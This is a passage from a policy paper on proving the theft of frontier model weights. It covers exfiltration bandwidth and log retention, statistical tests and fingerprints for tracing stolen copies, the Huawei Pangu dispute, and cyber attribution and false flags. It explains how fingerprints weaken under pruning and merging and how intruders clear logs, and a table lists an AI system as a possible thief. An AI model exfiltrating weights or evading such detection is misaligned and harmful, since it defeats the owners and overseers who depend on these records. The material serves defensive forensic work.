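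Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November and corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. A commentary on Lawfare, a national-security law site, described the crash-dump theory as having dropped from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". In the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis was a looser version of the theory, in which some operational error had let the key out and the intruders had then found it through the engineer's account. Microsoft had told the board that the errors in the post were "not material". The board disagreed, with good reason, because Microsoft couldn't rule out another theft by the same route without knowing how the intruders had got the key. It was also unclear whether the group had taken other keys.

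A certifier could have declared the key stolen on 27 June 2023, eleven days after the State Department's call. Waiting to learn how the key was taken would have delayed the declaration past the following March, when the board finished its review without an answer. If the certifier had included Microsoft's September explanation in its finding, it would have had to retract that explanation, which would have cast doubt on the finding of theft too. A declaration of theft should therefore leave out how the theft happened unless investigators have proved that separately.

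Storm-0558 had to use the signing key on Microsoft's own servers, where Microsoft could see the results. The owner of stolen weights cannot see what happens on the thief's machines, so it depends much more on records of copying and removal than Microsoft did. Those records should be easier to find, though, because a large model is hundreds of millions of times bigger than a signing key, which takes up a few kilobytes at most.

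### How visible a terabyte is

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time a thief needs to copy it is this size divided by the speed of the connection. The owner can usefully compare the transfer with normal traffic on the link, which in this example can carry 10 gigabits a second.

| Speed of transfer | Time to send the model | Amount sent per hour | Share of the link |
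|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | The whole model | 100% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 45 gigabytes | 1% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.45 gigabytes | 0.01% |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves can also compress the files, which shortens all of these times.

RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. This is right for the fastest transfer, which fills the link and should set off any alarm on traffic volume. But that transfer takes 13 minutes and would probably finish before anyone on duty had decided what the alarm meant, so the alarm has to cut the connection automatically. At 100 megabits a second, the owner has most of a day to react, if it knows what each machine normally sends. At the slowest speed, no single hour of traffic looks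 unusual, so the owner would have to keep a running total for each machine and destination over several months and have someone check it.

Owners can also physically limit the bandwidth between machines that hold weights and the outside world, as RAND suggests. If an unreleased model is behind a link limited to 1 megabit a second, a thief needs about three months to copy a terabyte of weights, and an owner who checks the traffic totals every month has three chances to notice. A busy public service couldn't work under that limit. A service that sends out a million word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits a second, which is enough to copy a terabyte in just under three days.

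Comparing outbound traffic with the size of the model can sometimes rule out a suspected theft over the network. For example, if the machines that held the weights sent out only 40 gigabytes during the whole suspect period, and the smallest usable copy of the model is larger than that, nobody removed the model over that network. This is about the strongest evidence an investigator can get that no theft took place, but it requires complete traffic records for the entire period and can't exclude a drive carried out by hand.

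### How far back the logs must go

How long an owner should keep its records depends on how long thieves go unnoticed. The best current figures come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates intrusions for its clients. In its 2025 cases, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically obtain remote jobs under false identities. A state that wanted a model's weights would probably behave more like these two groups than like the average criminal. At 1 megabit a second, a spy could send out a terabyte in about 93 days.

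Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases. An outside party told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14 per cent. Ransomware gangs account for much of this last group, since they have to contact the victim to demand a ransom. A thief who wants to use a model quietly would have no reason to announce the theft, so the owner has to rely on its own staff or a well-informed outsider. The figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true delays are probably longer.

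To reconstruct a theft, the owner needs logs that reach back to the break-in. They must cover the time the intruder spends finding the weights, the time the transfer takes and the time until somebody notices. If the intruder needs 30 days to find the weights and 93 to send them, the break-in is 123 days old when the transfer ends. An owner that deletes its logs after 90 days, a common standard, will by then have deleted its logs of the break-in and of the first three days of the transfer. If it discovers the theft a year later, because a suspiciously similar model has appeared, it needs 488 days of logs.

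Mandiant's hardest cases are in the same range. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a concealed program that gives intruders lasting access, lasted an average of 393 days, so 90-day logs covered less than a quarter of that time. Intruders install it on network appliances, which have little storage and can't run the usual security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that investigators often find few traces on these appliances to confirm that anyone was present.

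The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended a much longer period for signing keys. It said cloud companies should log all access to the keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggested keeping some valuable logs for ten years or more. The equivalent for weights would run from the day the first complete copy exists until two years after the model leaves the register. The owner could afford to keep the most important records that long because they are small. A million entries a day about reads of the weight files, at 500 bytes each, come to about 180 gigabytes a year, so five years of them would take up less space than the model. Full network records are far larger, but the owner could keep them for only the machines that hold weights.

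### How the proof can fail

**Missing or altered logs.** Mandiant reports that skilled intruders clear logs and disguise their changes to files. A victim that can't show how much it lost may have to assume the worst and announce it. A certifier can infer from such an announcement that the logs were poor, but can infer very little about whether anyone took the weights. Mandiant advises companies to send their logs to a central store immediately, before an intruder can reach them, and to set an alarm for any log that stops unexpectedly.

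A trigger needs a further safeguard because an accused state may claim that the owner forged the logs. The owner could deposit a hash of each day's logs with the certifier, which would expose any later changes to the logs. The hash would not show that the entries were true to begin with, so the certifier would still want matching records from someone else, such as the company that runs the network.

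An employee who is allowed to read the weights doesn't have to break in, so investigators have no unauthorised access to start from. A researcher who copies the model to a new machine for an experiment leaves the same entry in the storage log as one who is preparing to steal it. The owner can tell the two apart when the thief takes the copy out of its systems, if it has a record of that. Requiring a second person to approve every complete copy would make an unapproved one stand out before then, although two people working together could still get round the rule.

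When weights are stolen from a cloud host or supplier, the useful logs belong to that company, as they did in the attack on Fireworks' cloud provider that Greig describes. During the Storm-0558 investigation, Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that 21 June was the date the intruders had entered the department's mail. Microsoft later supplied logs that moved the date to 6 June. Commerce couldn't check for itself, because it had not bought the licence that included detailed logging and Microsoft had never collected the older data. British investigators had the same trouble verifying what Microsoft told them.

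An intruder who controls the host's systems can also bypass the owner's. Mandiant has seen attackers copy the virtual disks of rented machines straight from the host's storage, without touching the software that runs on those machines. The owner's logs would then have no record of the copying, even if they were complete and genuine. Contracts may not help either. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that an AI supplier's terms may include no duty to cooperate with a forensic investigation. The article also argues that conventional investigation works poorly or not at all for attacks on AI, including model theft. That is fair for poisoning training data or extracting a model through queries, but stealing weights means copying files, which ordinary logs can record if somebody keeps them. Hosts as well as developers should therefore have a duty to keep these logs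 and hand them over.

**A lack of evidence does not rule out theft.** After an intrusion, companies often announce that they have found no evidence of theft. The weight of that finding depends on how likely their logs were to show a theft. Suppose an intruder could read the weights for a week, and investigators initially put the probability of theft at 50 per cent. If they find no sign of a transfer, and the logs would have shown nine thefts in ten, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. If the logs would have shown only two in ten, it falls to about 44 per cent. The company could truthfully make the same announcement in both cases. Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, even though somebody outside the company was signing tokens with one of its keys.

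If an owner reports no evidence of theft, the certifier should ask which machines, routes and dates the logs covered, and how small a transfer they would have revealed. If the answers leave a large gap, the certifier can record access as proven and copying as undecided, and require the owner to keep its logs while the search for outside copies continues.

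## Testing whether a suspect model is a stolen copy

A suspect model may turn up before the owner has found any evidence of theft. A rival might release a model that behaves much like the owner's, or police might find weight files on a rented server. A hash will identify an exact copy, but if the thief has retrained or compressed the model, investigators have to show that its weights were derived from the owner's.

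Researchers have developed tests for whether a model is a stolen copy, largely to help developers protect their property. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides them into white-box tests, which require the suspect model's weights, and black-box tests, which only require prompting it and reading its answers. White-box tests give much stronger evidence, but a thief has little reason to hand over the weights.

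### With both sets of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents the white-box test with the firmest mathematical basis. The test's null hypothesis, the assumption it is meant to disprove, is that the two models are independent, meaning that they began training from separately drawn random weights. Two models can be independent in this sense even if they share training data and design.

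The test relies on the fact that the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. Each layer contains a block of several thousand hidden units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own row of weights, then passes the result on through its own column of weights. If unit 5 and unit 900 swap places and their rows and columns move with them, the model gives exactly the same answers.

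The order of the units doesn't affect training either. The starting weights are random, so every order is equally likely, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. Shuffling the units before training therefore leads to the same model as shuffling them afterwards. So a tester can shuffle the units of a finished model to get another model that the training run was just as likely to produce, without training anything.

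Suppose the owner's model is A and the suspect is B. If B is independent of A, its units have no reason to line up with A's real order any better than with a shuffled one. If somebody made B by retraining a copy of A, unit 5 in B is a modified version of unit 5 in A, and the real order fits much better. The test then has three steps:

1. Compute a score *s* for how similar A and B are, such as the distance between their weights with a minus sign in front.
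2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random *T* times, and compute the same score for each shuffled version against B.
3. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of shuffled versions that score at least *s*) / (*T* + 1). (The paper breaks ties at random.)

If the real order fits better than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, which means that independent models would produce so good a fit by luck once in a hundred tests. The p-value is not the chance that the accused is innocent.

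One false match in a hundred is far too many for a rule that starts an international emergency, and reaching one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. Zhu and colleagues get round this with a different score. They pair each hidden unit in A with a similar one in B, choosing the pairs that give the best overall fit, and then check whether the pairs come in the same order. If there are *h* units and A's unit *i* is paired with B's unit π(*i*), the rank correlation is

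*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

The statistic *r* equals 1 when every unit's partner is in the same position, and is close to 0 when the pairing is random. Statisticians know how *r* behaves for random orders, so a standard formula converts it into a p-value without shuffling. Zhu and colleagues calculate a p-value for each layer and combine them into one for the whole model.

In a trial on 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, the test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. Some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B follow.

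| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Descended from it? | Difference in outputs (log scale, lower means more alike) | p-value from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original LLaMA 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | Below 2.2 × 10^-308 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | Below 2.2 × 10^-308 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | Below 2.2 × 10^-308 |

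The number 2.2 × 10^-308 is about the smallest that the software can represent at full precision. Llemma is the most impressive result because successive developers had trained it on another 750 billion word fragments, equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own training. The table also shows that similar behaviour is poor evidence of copying. Their outputs make the original LLaMA look more closely related to Llama 2 than CodeLlama does, although Meta trained the original LLaMA separately and built CodeLlama from Llama 2.

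The exact p-values are valid only if the two models have the same architecture and nobody has deliberately rearranged the suspect's weights. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a more tolerant test, which checks whether two linked sets of weights in each block line up in the same way. This test also identified all 69 related pairs, and it still gave a match when the researchers replaced any one of the 32 blocks in a Llama 2 descendant with a block trained from scratch. It also works after pruning (deleting weights or whole layers to make a smaller model). The researchers used it to identify which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made Llama 3.2 3B.

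The tolerant test has no proven false-match rate, although its values on the 141 independent pairs were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be. The researchers also trained two models on the same data by the same method, starting from different random weights, and compared them at four points. The values ranged from 0.809 to 0.027. A certifier using the 5 per cent threshold common in social science would have wrongly called the pair a match at 0.027. A threshold of one in a billion would have avoided this error and still caught all 69 related pairs.

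Published results for newer white-box tests are similarly good. *AWM*, which also matches up weights, separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without an error, even though the related models had been heavily modified, including by long further training, pruning and upcycling (building a larger model out of copies of a smaller one's layers). With only 90 unrelated pairs tested, the false-match rate could still be about 3 per cent. *SELF* (2025) measured the distance between Llama 2 7B and six fine-tuned versions of it. All six distances were below 13, and anything under 24 counts as a match. An older method missed some of the six.

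### With query access only

When the suspect model is available only through a website or a paid service, the owner has to rely on the model's answers. The owner can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, which means training or editing its own model to give a fixed, unusual reply to a few secret prompts. A suspect model that gives the same replies is very likely a descendant of the owner's model.

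*FPEdit* (2025) plants its fingerprint by editing a small part of the weights, and reports a false-positive rate of 0 per cent on every model tested. The fingerprint weakens if somebody averages the model's weights with another model's, and fewer of the planted replies survive as the other model's share grows. Pruning can do even more damage. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that the success rate of its own fingerprint fell below 30 per cent under three kinds of pruning, two of which used a pruning ratio of only 5 per cent. A second measure, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, stayed above 0.74. *EverTracer* calls this "a strong and reliable fingerprint signal", which seems generous. A certifier would want to know how often an innocent model scores as high.

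Further training has long been the main test of whether fingerprints last, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers began testing against merging later, so there is probably less evidence about whether fingerprints survive it. Planting a fingerprint also requires the owner to act before the theft and to mark every version worth stealing.

Some fingerprinting methods do not require the owner to plant anything in the model beforehand. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts that the owner's model and its descendants answer in a distinctive way, and finds that a few hundred are enough. *Stemma* (2026) builds its fingerprint from the scores that the owner's model gives to possible next words, and needs only ordinary text from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to detect the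 test or alter its answers, which is reasonable if a start-up ignored a licence but not if an intelligence service stole the weights.

Other tests measure whether two models answer more alike than unrelated models usually do. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models from different developers can resemble each other, which produces false matches, and that a heavily customised copy can stop resembling its parent, which hides a true match. Using more prompts reduces statistical noise but not these errors.

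*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives exact p-values from queries to the suspect model. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model retains texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The owner, who knows the order, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text and checks whether later texts get higher probabilities. Because the order was random, a model trained independently can show such a trend only by chance.

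The researchers tried this test on more than 40 models that others had derived from two families of open research models with 1 to 12 billion weights, either by fine-tuning them or by averaging fine-tuned versions. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models whose retraining had made them much worse at predicting text. The test also showed, with a p-value of 10^-60, that the documentation of one widely used research model names the wrong training data.

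The trend is very weak, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test can take millions of queries. After one model had been trained on another 2.3 trillion word fragments, the researchers had to run 256 million fragments through it to get a p-value below 10^-4. At 64 fragments per query, that takes four million queries, which the company running a suspect service would probably notice.

### Distilled models

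A distilled model can behave very much like its parent without matching it on a weights test. Zhu and colleagues treat the two models as independent because the student starts from its own random weights. Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same answers. Distillation trains the student to give answers close to the parent's, but it doesn't train the student's 500th hidden unit to resemble the parent's 500th. A negative result is therefore correct, since nobody copied the parent's weights.

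Some "distilled" models are exceptions and do match. DistilGPT-2 learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-2, but its makers initialized it with some of GPT-2's weights, and the tolerant test gave a value of about 10^-63.

Black-box tests distinguish less clearly between a stolen copy and a student model trained on the owner's outputs. The student is not strictly independent of the owner's training run, and it might pick up planted replies or faint traces of the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and averaged models, not students. A company whose service matches on a black-box test could therefore claim that it had only distilled the owner's model. Distillation would not be theft under the working definition, but a certifier would need the weights to check the claim.

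### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) by Yoon, Chun and colleagues, based this claim on a white-box fingerprint.

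Each layer of a language model contains four attention matrices, Q, K, V and O, which govern how the model relates words to one another. Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights in each matrix vary (their standard deviation) and plotted the results layer by layer, giving one curve for each type of matrix. They then computed how closely the curves of two models follow each other. Huawei's Pangu and Qwen scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen and trained the result further.

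Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying that the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's released code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business site TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the usual rules, Yicai Global reported in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Huawei's explanation is plausible, and shared code does not show that the weights have a common origin.

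Critics objected that the fingerprint also gives high scores to models with no common origin. The paper reports scores of up to 0.9 between different models in the Qwen family, not far below Pangu's 0.927. It also shows that known descendants, including one upcycled model, keep their parents' curves. This shows only that the method finds true matches, and the paper doesn't report a false positive rate.

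Zhu and colleagues can calculate how often independent models will reach a given result, but Yoon and colleagues can't, because nobody knows how unrelated models should score on their test. Unrelated models already tend to have curves that rise and fall together, and twelve models are too few to show how similar their curves can be. Yoon and colleagues' result was a good reason to investigate Huawei's model, but it did not prove the accusation.

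The accusers were also hard to question. Their paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue describes a single unnamed author claiming to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Somebody later deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained. The South China Morning Post, which published *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*, disclosed in the article that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

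Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B under a licence that allows others to build on it, so even proof that the other model was derived from it would have shown a failure to give credit, not weight theft. Both sets of weights were public, so outsiders could check the claim with better-tested methods, but neither company is known to have asked an independent laboratory to settle it. In a dispute over a secret frontier model, outsiders would need such a laboratory to check the claim at all.

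### Comparison by a neutral laboratory

A neutral laboratory would have to compare two sets of weights that neither side will publish, and guard against cheating by both.

The owner could cheat by retraining a model that the accused has already released and presenting the result as its own stolen original. The weights tests would show a match but not which model came first. To prevent this, the owner would compute a hash of the weight files when the parties list its model on the register, and lodge the hash with the certifier. The laboratory would later check the files against it. The owner should also deposit hashes of any secret prompts and of the training order, so that it can't choose them later to suit the suspect model. Other developers would also have a reason to deposit hashes, because a hash from before the alleged theft would prove that a falsely accused company already had its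 model.

In a sealed examination, both sides would inspect the hardware and software of a machine with no network connection, then load their files onto it. The machine would run an agreed test and print one p-value per layer, and the parties would then destroy its storage. They might not need to bring complete models, because one of the scores that Zhu and colleagues use needs only a single matrix from each layer. In Llama 7B these matrices make up about a fifth of the weights, and nobody could run the model with them alone. If the owner had deposited a separate hash for each matrix, the laboratory could check the matrices against the hashes without seeing the rest of the model.

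The accused might submit a different model from the one under suspicion. The laboratory could send the same prompts to the submitted files and to the accused's public service and compare the answers, but this fails if the accused has no public service. The training-order test needs less cooperation. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that an owner who wants to keep its training data private could disclose only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. A laboratory could then run the test itself on the accused's public service.

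In theory, cryptography could remove the need for a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody ran a stated calculation on a committed file and got a stated result, without revealing the file. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion weights had produced a given output. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times as large. Comparing two models is also a different calculation, and because each side keeps its file secret from the other, they would have to run it jointly, using methods that make it slower.

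Of these three methods, only the advance deposit is ready for frontier models, since an ordinary computer can hash a terabyte in under an hour. Nobody is known to have put two unreleased frontier models through a sealed examination or produced a cryptographic proof that one descends from another. Zhu and colleagues' largest comparisons involved models with 70 billion weights, including the leaked Miqu, which matched Llama 2. Computing should not be a serious obstacle, because *AWM* takes less than 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, but getting rival states to trust the machine and the people running it is probably harder. A laboratory could start by rehearsing the examination on the largest openly published models and their known descendants.

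### A thief who keeps the copy secret

The main limit of these tests is that they require access to a suspect model. The thieves that governments fear most are states that could run a stolen model on a closed network, for their own analysts or weapons designers. Outsiders could not query that model, let alone compare its weights.

Text that the holder publishes could provide a little evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to recognise a model from its writing alone. One version of their test needs several hundred thousand word fragments, even when the holder hasn't changed the model. Another needs only a few hundred, but the owner has to repeat the last part of its training run several times on reshuffled data. In trials with very small models, this second version stopped working once the holder had fine-tuned the copy on about 1 per cent as much data as the original training used. An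 owner would also need to know which texts to suspect.

A trigger that required a matching model would almost never apply to theft by a careful state. The rule should therefore accept either a match or proof from the owner's records that a usable copy left its systems.

### What a match leaves open

A strong match on the weights shows that two models share an origin. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a model derived from the owner's from one that only shares an ancestor with it. If two companies start from Kimi K2.5, their models will match even though neither stole anything. An owner that built on an open model therefore has to show that the suspect model also shares the owner's own changes. A frontier developer that trained its model from scratch doesn't have this problem, but it still has to rule out authorised copies, such as those held by a cloud host.

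If the owner rules these out, the match proves that the weights left its control at some point. It doesn't show when they left, but comparing the suspect model with several saved versions of the owner's model might reveal which one was taken, and so which logs to search.

A match does not prove that the holder stole the weights. The holder may have bought the copy from a criminal group, received it from an allied intelligence service or downloaded it from a torrent. It may not know that the weights were stolen if a supplier sold it the model as original work. Under the working definition, a certifier can confirm the theft in all of these cases. To accuse the holder of the theft, investigators need separate evidence of how the holder got the copy.

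## Establishing who did it, and how long that takes

Investigators trying to identify the thief start with the same logs and files that prove copying, but these are rarely enough on their own. An owner's network records might show a terabyte leaving for a rented server abroad, but not who rented the server, who typed the commands or who was paying that person.

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the human who operated it, and to the party ultimately responsible. Which kind a decision-maker needs depends on what they want to do. Police can seize a server once they know where the weights went, but they need to identify a person to make an arrest. A government that wants to punish another state needs evidence that the state was behind that person.

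### From a machine to an organisation

The "Q Model" in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into a tactical level (how the intruder got in and what they did), an operational level (what kind of operation it was and what kind of group could run it) and a strategic level (who was responsible, and why). Analysts usually become less certain as they move from the tactical level to the strategic, because they can establish from a log how an intruder entered but have to infer a motive.

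At the tactical level, analysts look for habits and leftovers:

- **Infrastructure.** Intruders reuse servers and domain names to save money, which can link one break-in to another.
- **Code.** They also reuse software. Researchers were reasonably sure that the authors of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also wrote a spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared modules that few people had.
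- **Working hours.** When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, they pointed out that the officers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.
- **Language.** Slang, file names and keyboard settings can suggest where a programmer comes from.
- **Mistakes.** The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had once posted alongside his real email address.

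Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that attackers can easily fake their working hours and language. Analysts still use these clues, mainly to check a theory they already have.

At the operational level, analysts combine the technical clues with everything else they know and compare several explanations. In a weight theft, they would ask who has enough chips to run the stolen model and what else the intruder took. An intruder who copied the weights and the software for serving them but ignored the customer database probably meant to use the model. At the strategic level, senior officials look for flaws in the preferred explanation. If the stakes are high enough, they may have a second team redo the whole analysis.

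Investigators often link a machine to an organisation through one careless person. In June 2014 the security firm CrowdStrike published a report on a group it called Putter Panda. A CrowdStrike researcher had used domain registration records to connect a hacker's nickname, "cpyy", to a man named Chen Ping. Details in pictures from the "office" folder of Chen's online photo album led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military signals unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they report that FireEye and Kaspersky, two other security firms, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

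Intelligence agencies can draw on far more than computer evidence. In the late 1990s, spies broke into the networks of the Pentagon, NASA and several American universities, in a campaign that investigators called Moonlight Maze. The investigators also used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead photographs of suspect buildings for signs of newly installed communications equipment. That let them blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which the computer evidence alone had not. A certifier with no intelligence service would therefore depend on governments for some of the best evidence, and those governments might be parties to the dispute.

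In September 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, a short manual that lists five kinds of evidence: tradecraft (an intruder's habitual methods), infrastructure, malware, intent, and information from outside sources such as security companies. The guide describes tradecraft as the most important because habits are harder to change than tools. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* gives practitioners a similar list but adds the choice of victim, which matters a lot here because only a few companies have frontier weights to steal.

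The guide's most useful advice for a certifier is to judge separately who carried out the operation, what they wanted, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. Analysts can then be confident about who the hackers are while admitting that they know little about a sponsor. According to the guide, agencies can sometimes attribute an operation within hours, but many cases take weeks or months.

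### Technical, political and legal attribution

Security companies, governments and courts can mean different things when they say who was behind an intrusion. The *Attribution Tracker*, a public database run by the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), sorts attributions partly by whether they are technical, political or legal. A technical attribution infers the culprit from the intruder's methods and tools, and usually comes from a security company. A political attribution is a public accusation by officials, and a legal one aims at a prosecution or a finding that a state broke the rules.

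Political attributions usually come with the least evidence. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 of them by four governments, 109 from the United States and the rest from Germany, Australia and Japan. Only some mentioned any evidence, and only a few gave a level of confidence. On 7 October 2016, the American government formally accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee. The law professor William Banks writes in *State Responsibility & Attribution of Cyber Intrusions* (2017) that the government's statement "provided no evidence to support its assessment".

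Governments say so little because an accusation with full evidence can reveal how their spies work, as *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) explains. The paper adds that thin evidence leaves outsiders unsure whether the accuser has the right culprit. An accusation without evidence may well be correct, but a state that has promised to act on a proven theft can't check the accusation, which makes it a poor basis for a binding duty.

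Legal attribution can depend on facts that computers don't record. American law defines economic espionage as stealing a trade secret while "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government" or its agent, as Eichensehr (2020) notes. An engineer who copies weights for a foreign ministry has therefore committed economic espionage, but copying the same files for a rival start-up would be ordinary theft of trade secrets, even though the logs would look identical.

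Under international law, as set out in articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state would therefore be responsible for a theft of weights if it hired a gang to carry it out, but probably not if it only bought the files from the gang afterwards, even though it would hold the same model in both cases.

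**Confidence levels** describe how strong the evidence is, and the 2018 guide explains them in terms close to a courtroom's. High confidence means the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case against anyone else. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are large gaps.

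American intelligence analysts distinguish confidence from likelihood. They can judge that a state "probably" ordered a theft but have low confidence in that judgement because, for example, it rests on a single source. Agencies can also disagree about the same evidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence. A trigger that required "high confidence" would therefore need to specify which agencies had to hold it.

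### Who the thief might be

| Possible thief | Evidence pointing that way | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A state's own service | Months of quiet access, rare software flaws, servers known from earlier spying | Another state may copy its methods or use its servers |
| A proxy working for a state | A private hacker or contractor who takes orders or money from officials | Technical evidence stops at the proxy; the orders turn up only in intercepted messages or witness accounts |
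| Criminals | A ransom demand, an offer to sell, theft of anything saleable | They may sell the weights to a state, or a state may pose as criminals |
| An insider | A permitted account reading files it had no reason to read, a missing drive | Somebody may have stolen the employee's password |
| A rival company | A product whose weights match the owner's | The company may have bought the model without knowing its origin |
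| An AI system | Thousands of actions at machine speed, matching traces on its developer's machines | A person may have been directing it |

These categories overlap. An employee may also work for a foreign intelligence service, which may pass the weights to a company. Proxies are the hardest for investigators because, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* explains, states can hide their part in an operation by giving the work to people outside the government. Even perfect logs would then identify only the contractor.

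Investigators' expectations can also influence whom they blame. In the data that Derian-Toth and colleagues used, covering 2015 to early 2020, 75 per cent of state-sponsored operations were attributed to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. This makes the four countries sensible places to look first. But the figure comes from public accusations in English, which American officials and companies make more often than anyone else, so it partly reflects who makes the accusations. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts can drift towards the answer their superiors expect. An American laboratory whose weights were stolen would probably suspect China first, perhaps correctly, but a thief from elsewhere could also count on that suspicion.

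### False flags

A false flag is evidence planted to make one actor's operation look like another's. A well-documented example is Olympic Destroyer, a program that attacked the computers of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. It knocked out the stadium's Wi-Fi and kept some spectators from printing their tickets. Researchers who analyzed the program found code resembling the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups, and different companies pointed to different countries.

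The strongest clue pointed to North Korea, but it was fake. Microsoft's programming tools leave a small hidden block in each program they build, which lists the tools used. The block in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky found that the programmers had built the rest of Olympic Destroyer with newer tools than the block listed, which showed that somebody had copied the block from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky published this on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

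American intelligence had apparently reached a conclusion earlier. On 24 February, *The Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. On 19 October 2020, the Justice Department unsealed charges against six Russian officers, and the British government publicly blamed Russia. These public accusations came 983 days after the attack and 968 days after the *Post* report.

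The disguise seems to have misled American intelligence for two weeks at most, but outsiders had much less evidence. This fits a view reported by The Cipher Brief that a false flag may be meant less to fool intelligence services than to undermine public confidence in an accusation, and so weaken the political will to respond. An international trigger would be vulnerable to such doubt, because several governments would have to accept a finding that one of them could explain only by revealing secrets.

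Turla, a Russian hacking group, misled investigators without having to forge anything. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the NSA reported that it had taken over tools and control servers belonging to an Iranian group. It used them to search computers in at least 35 countries for back doors that the Iranians had left, and stole information from some of their victims. The two agencies concluded that the Iranians had almost certainly not known. The British agency had itself described two of the tools as Turla's own in November 2017, and it took nearly two years to say publicly that they came from Iran. (The US Justice Department later identified Turla as a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service.)

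A victim who traced the stolen files would have found a real server run by Iranians, but could still have been wrong to accuse Iran. Turla may have used the Iranians' servers more for their access to victims than for disguise. If a spy entered an AI developer's network through a criminal gang's existing access, the developer's logs could be complete and accurate and still lead investigators to the gang.

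False flags have much less effect on confirmation. Forged Korean comments in a piece of malware don't change how many bytes left the building.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

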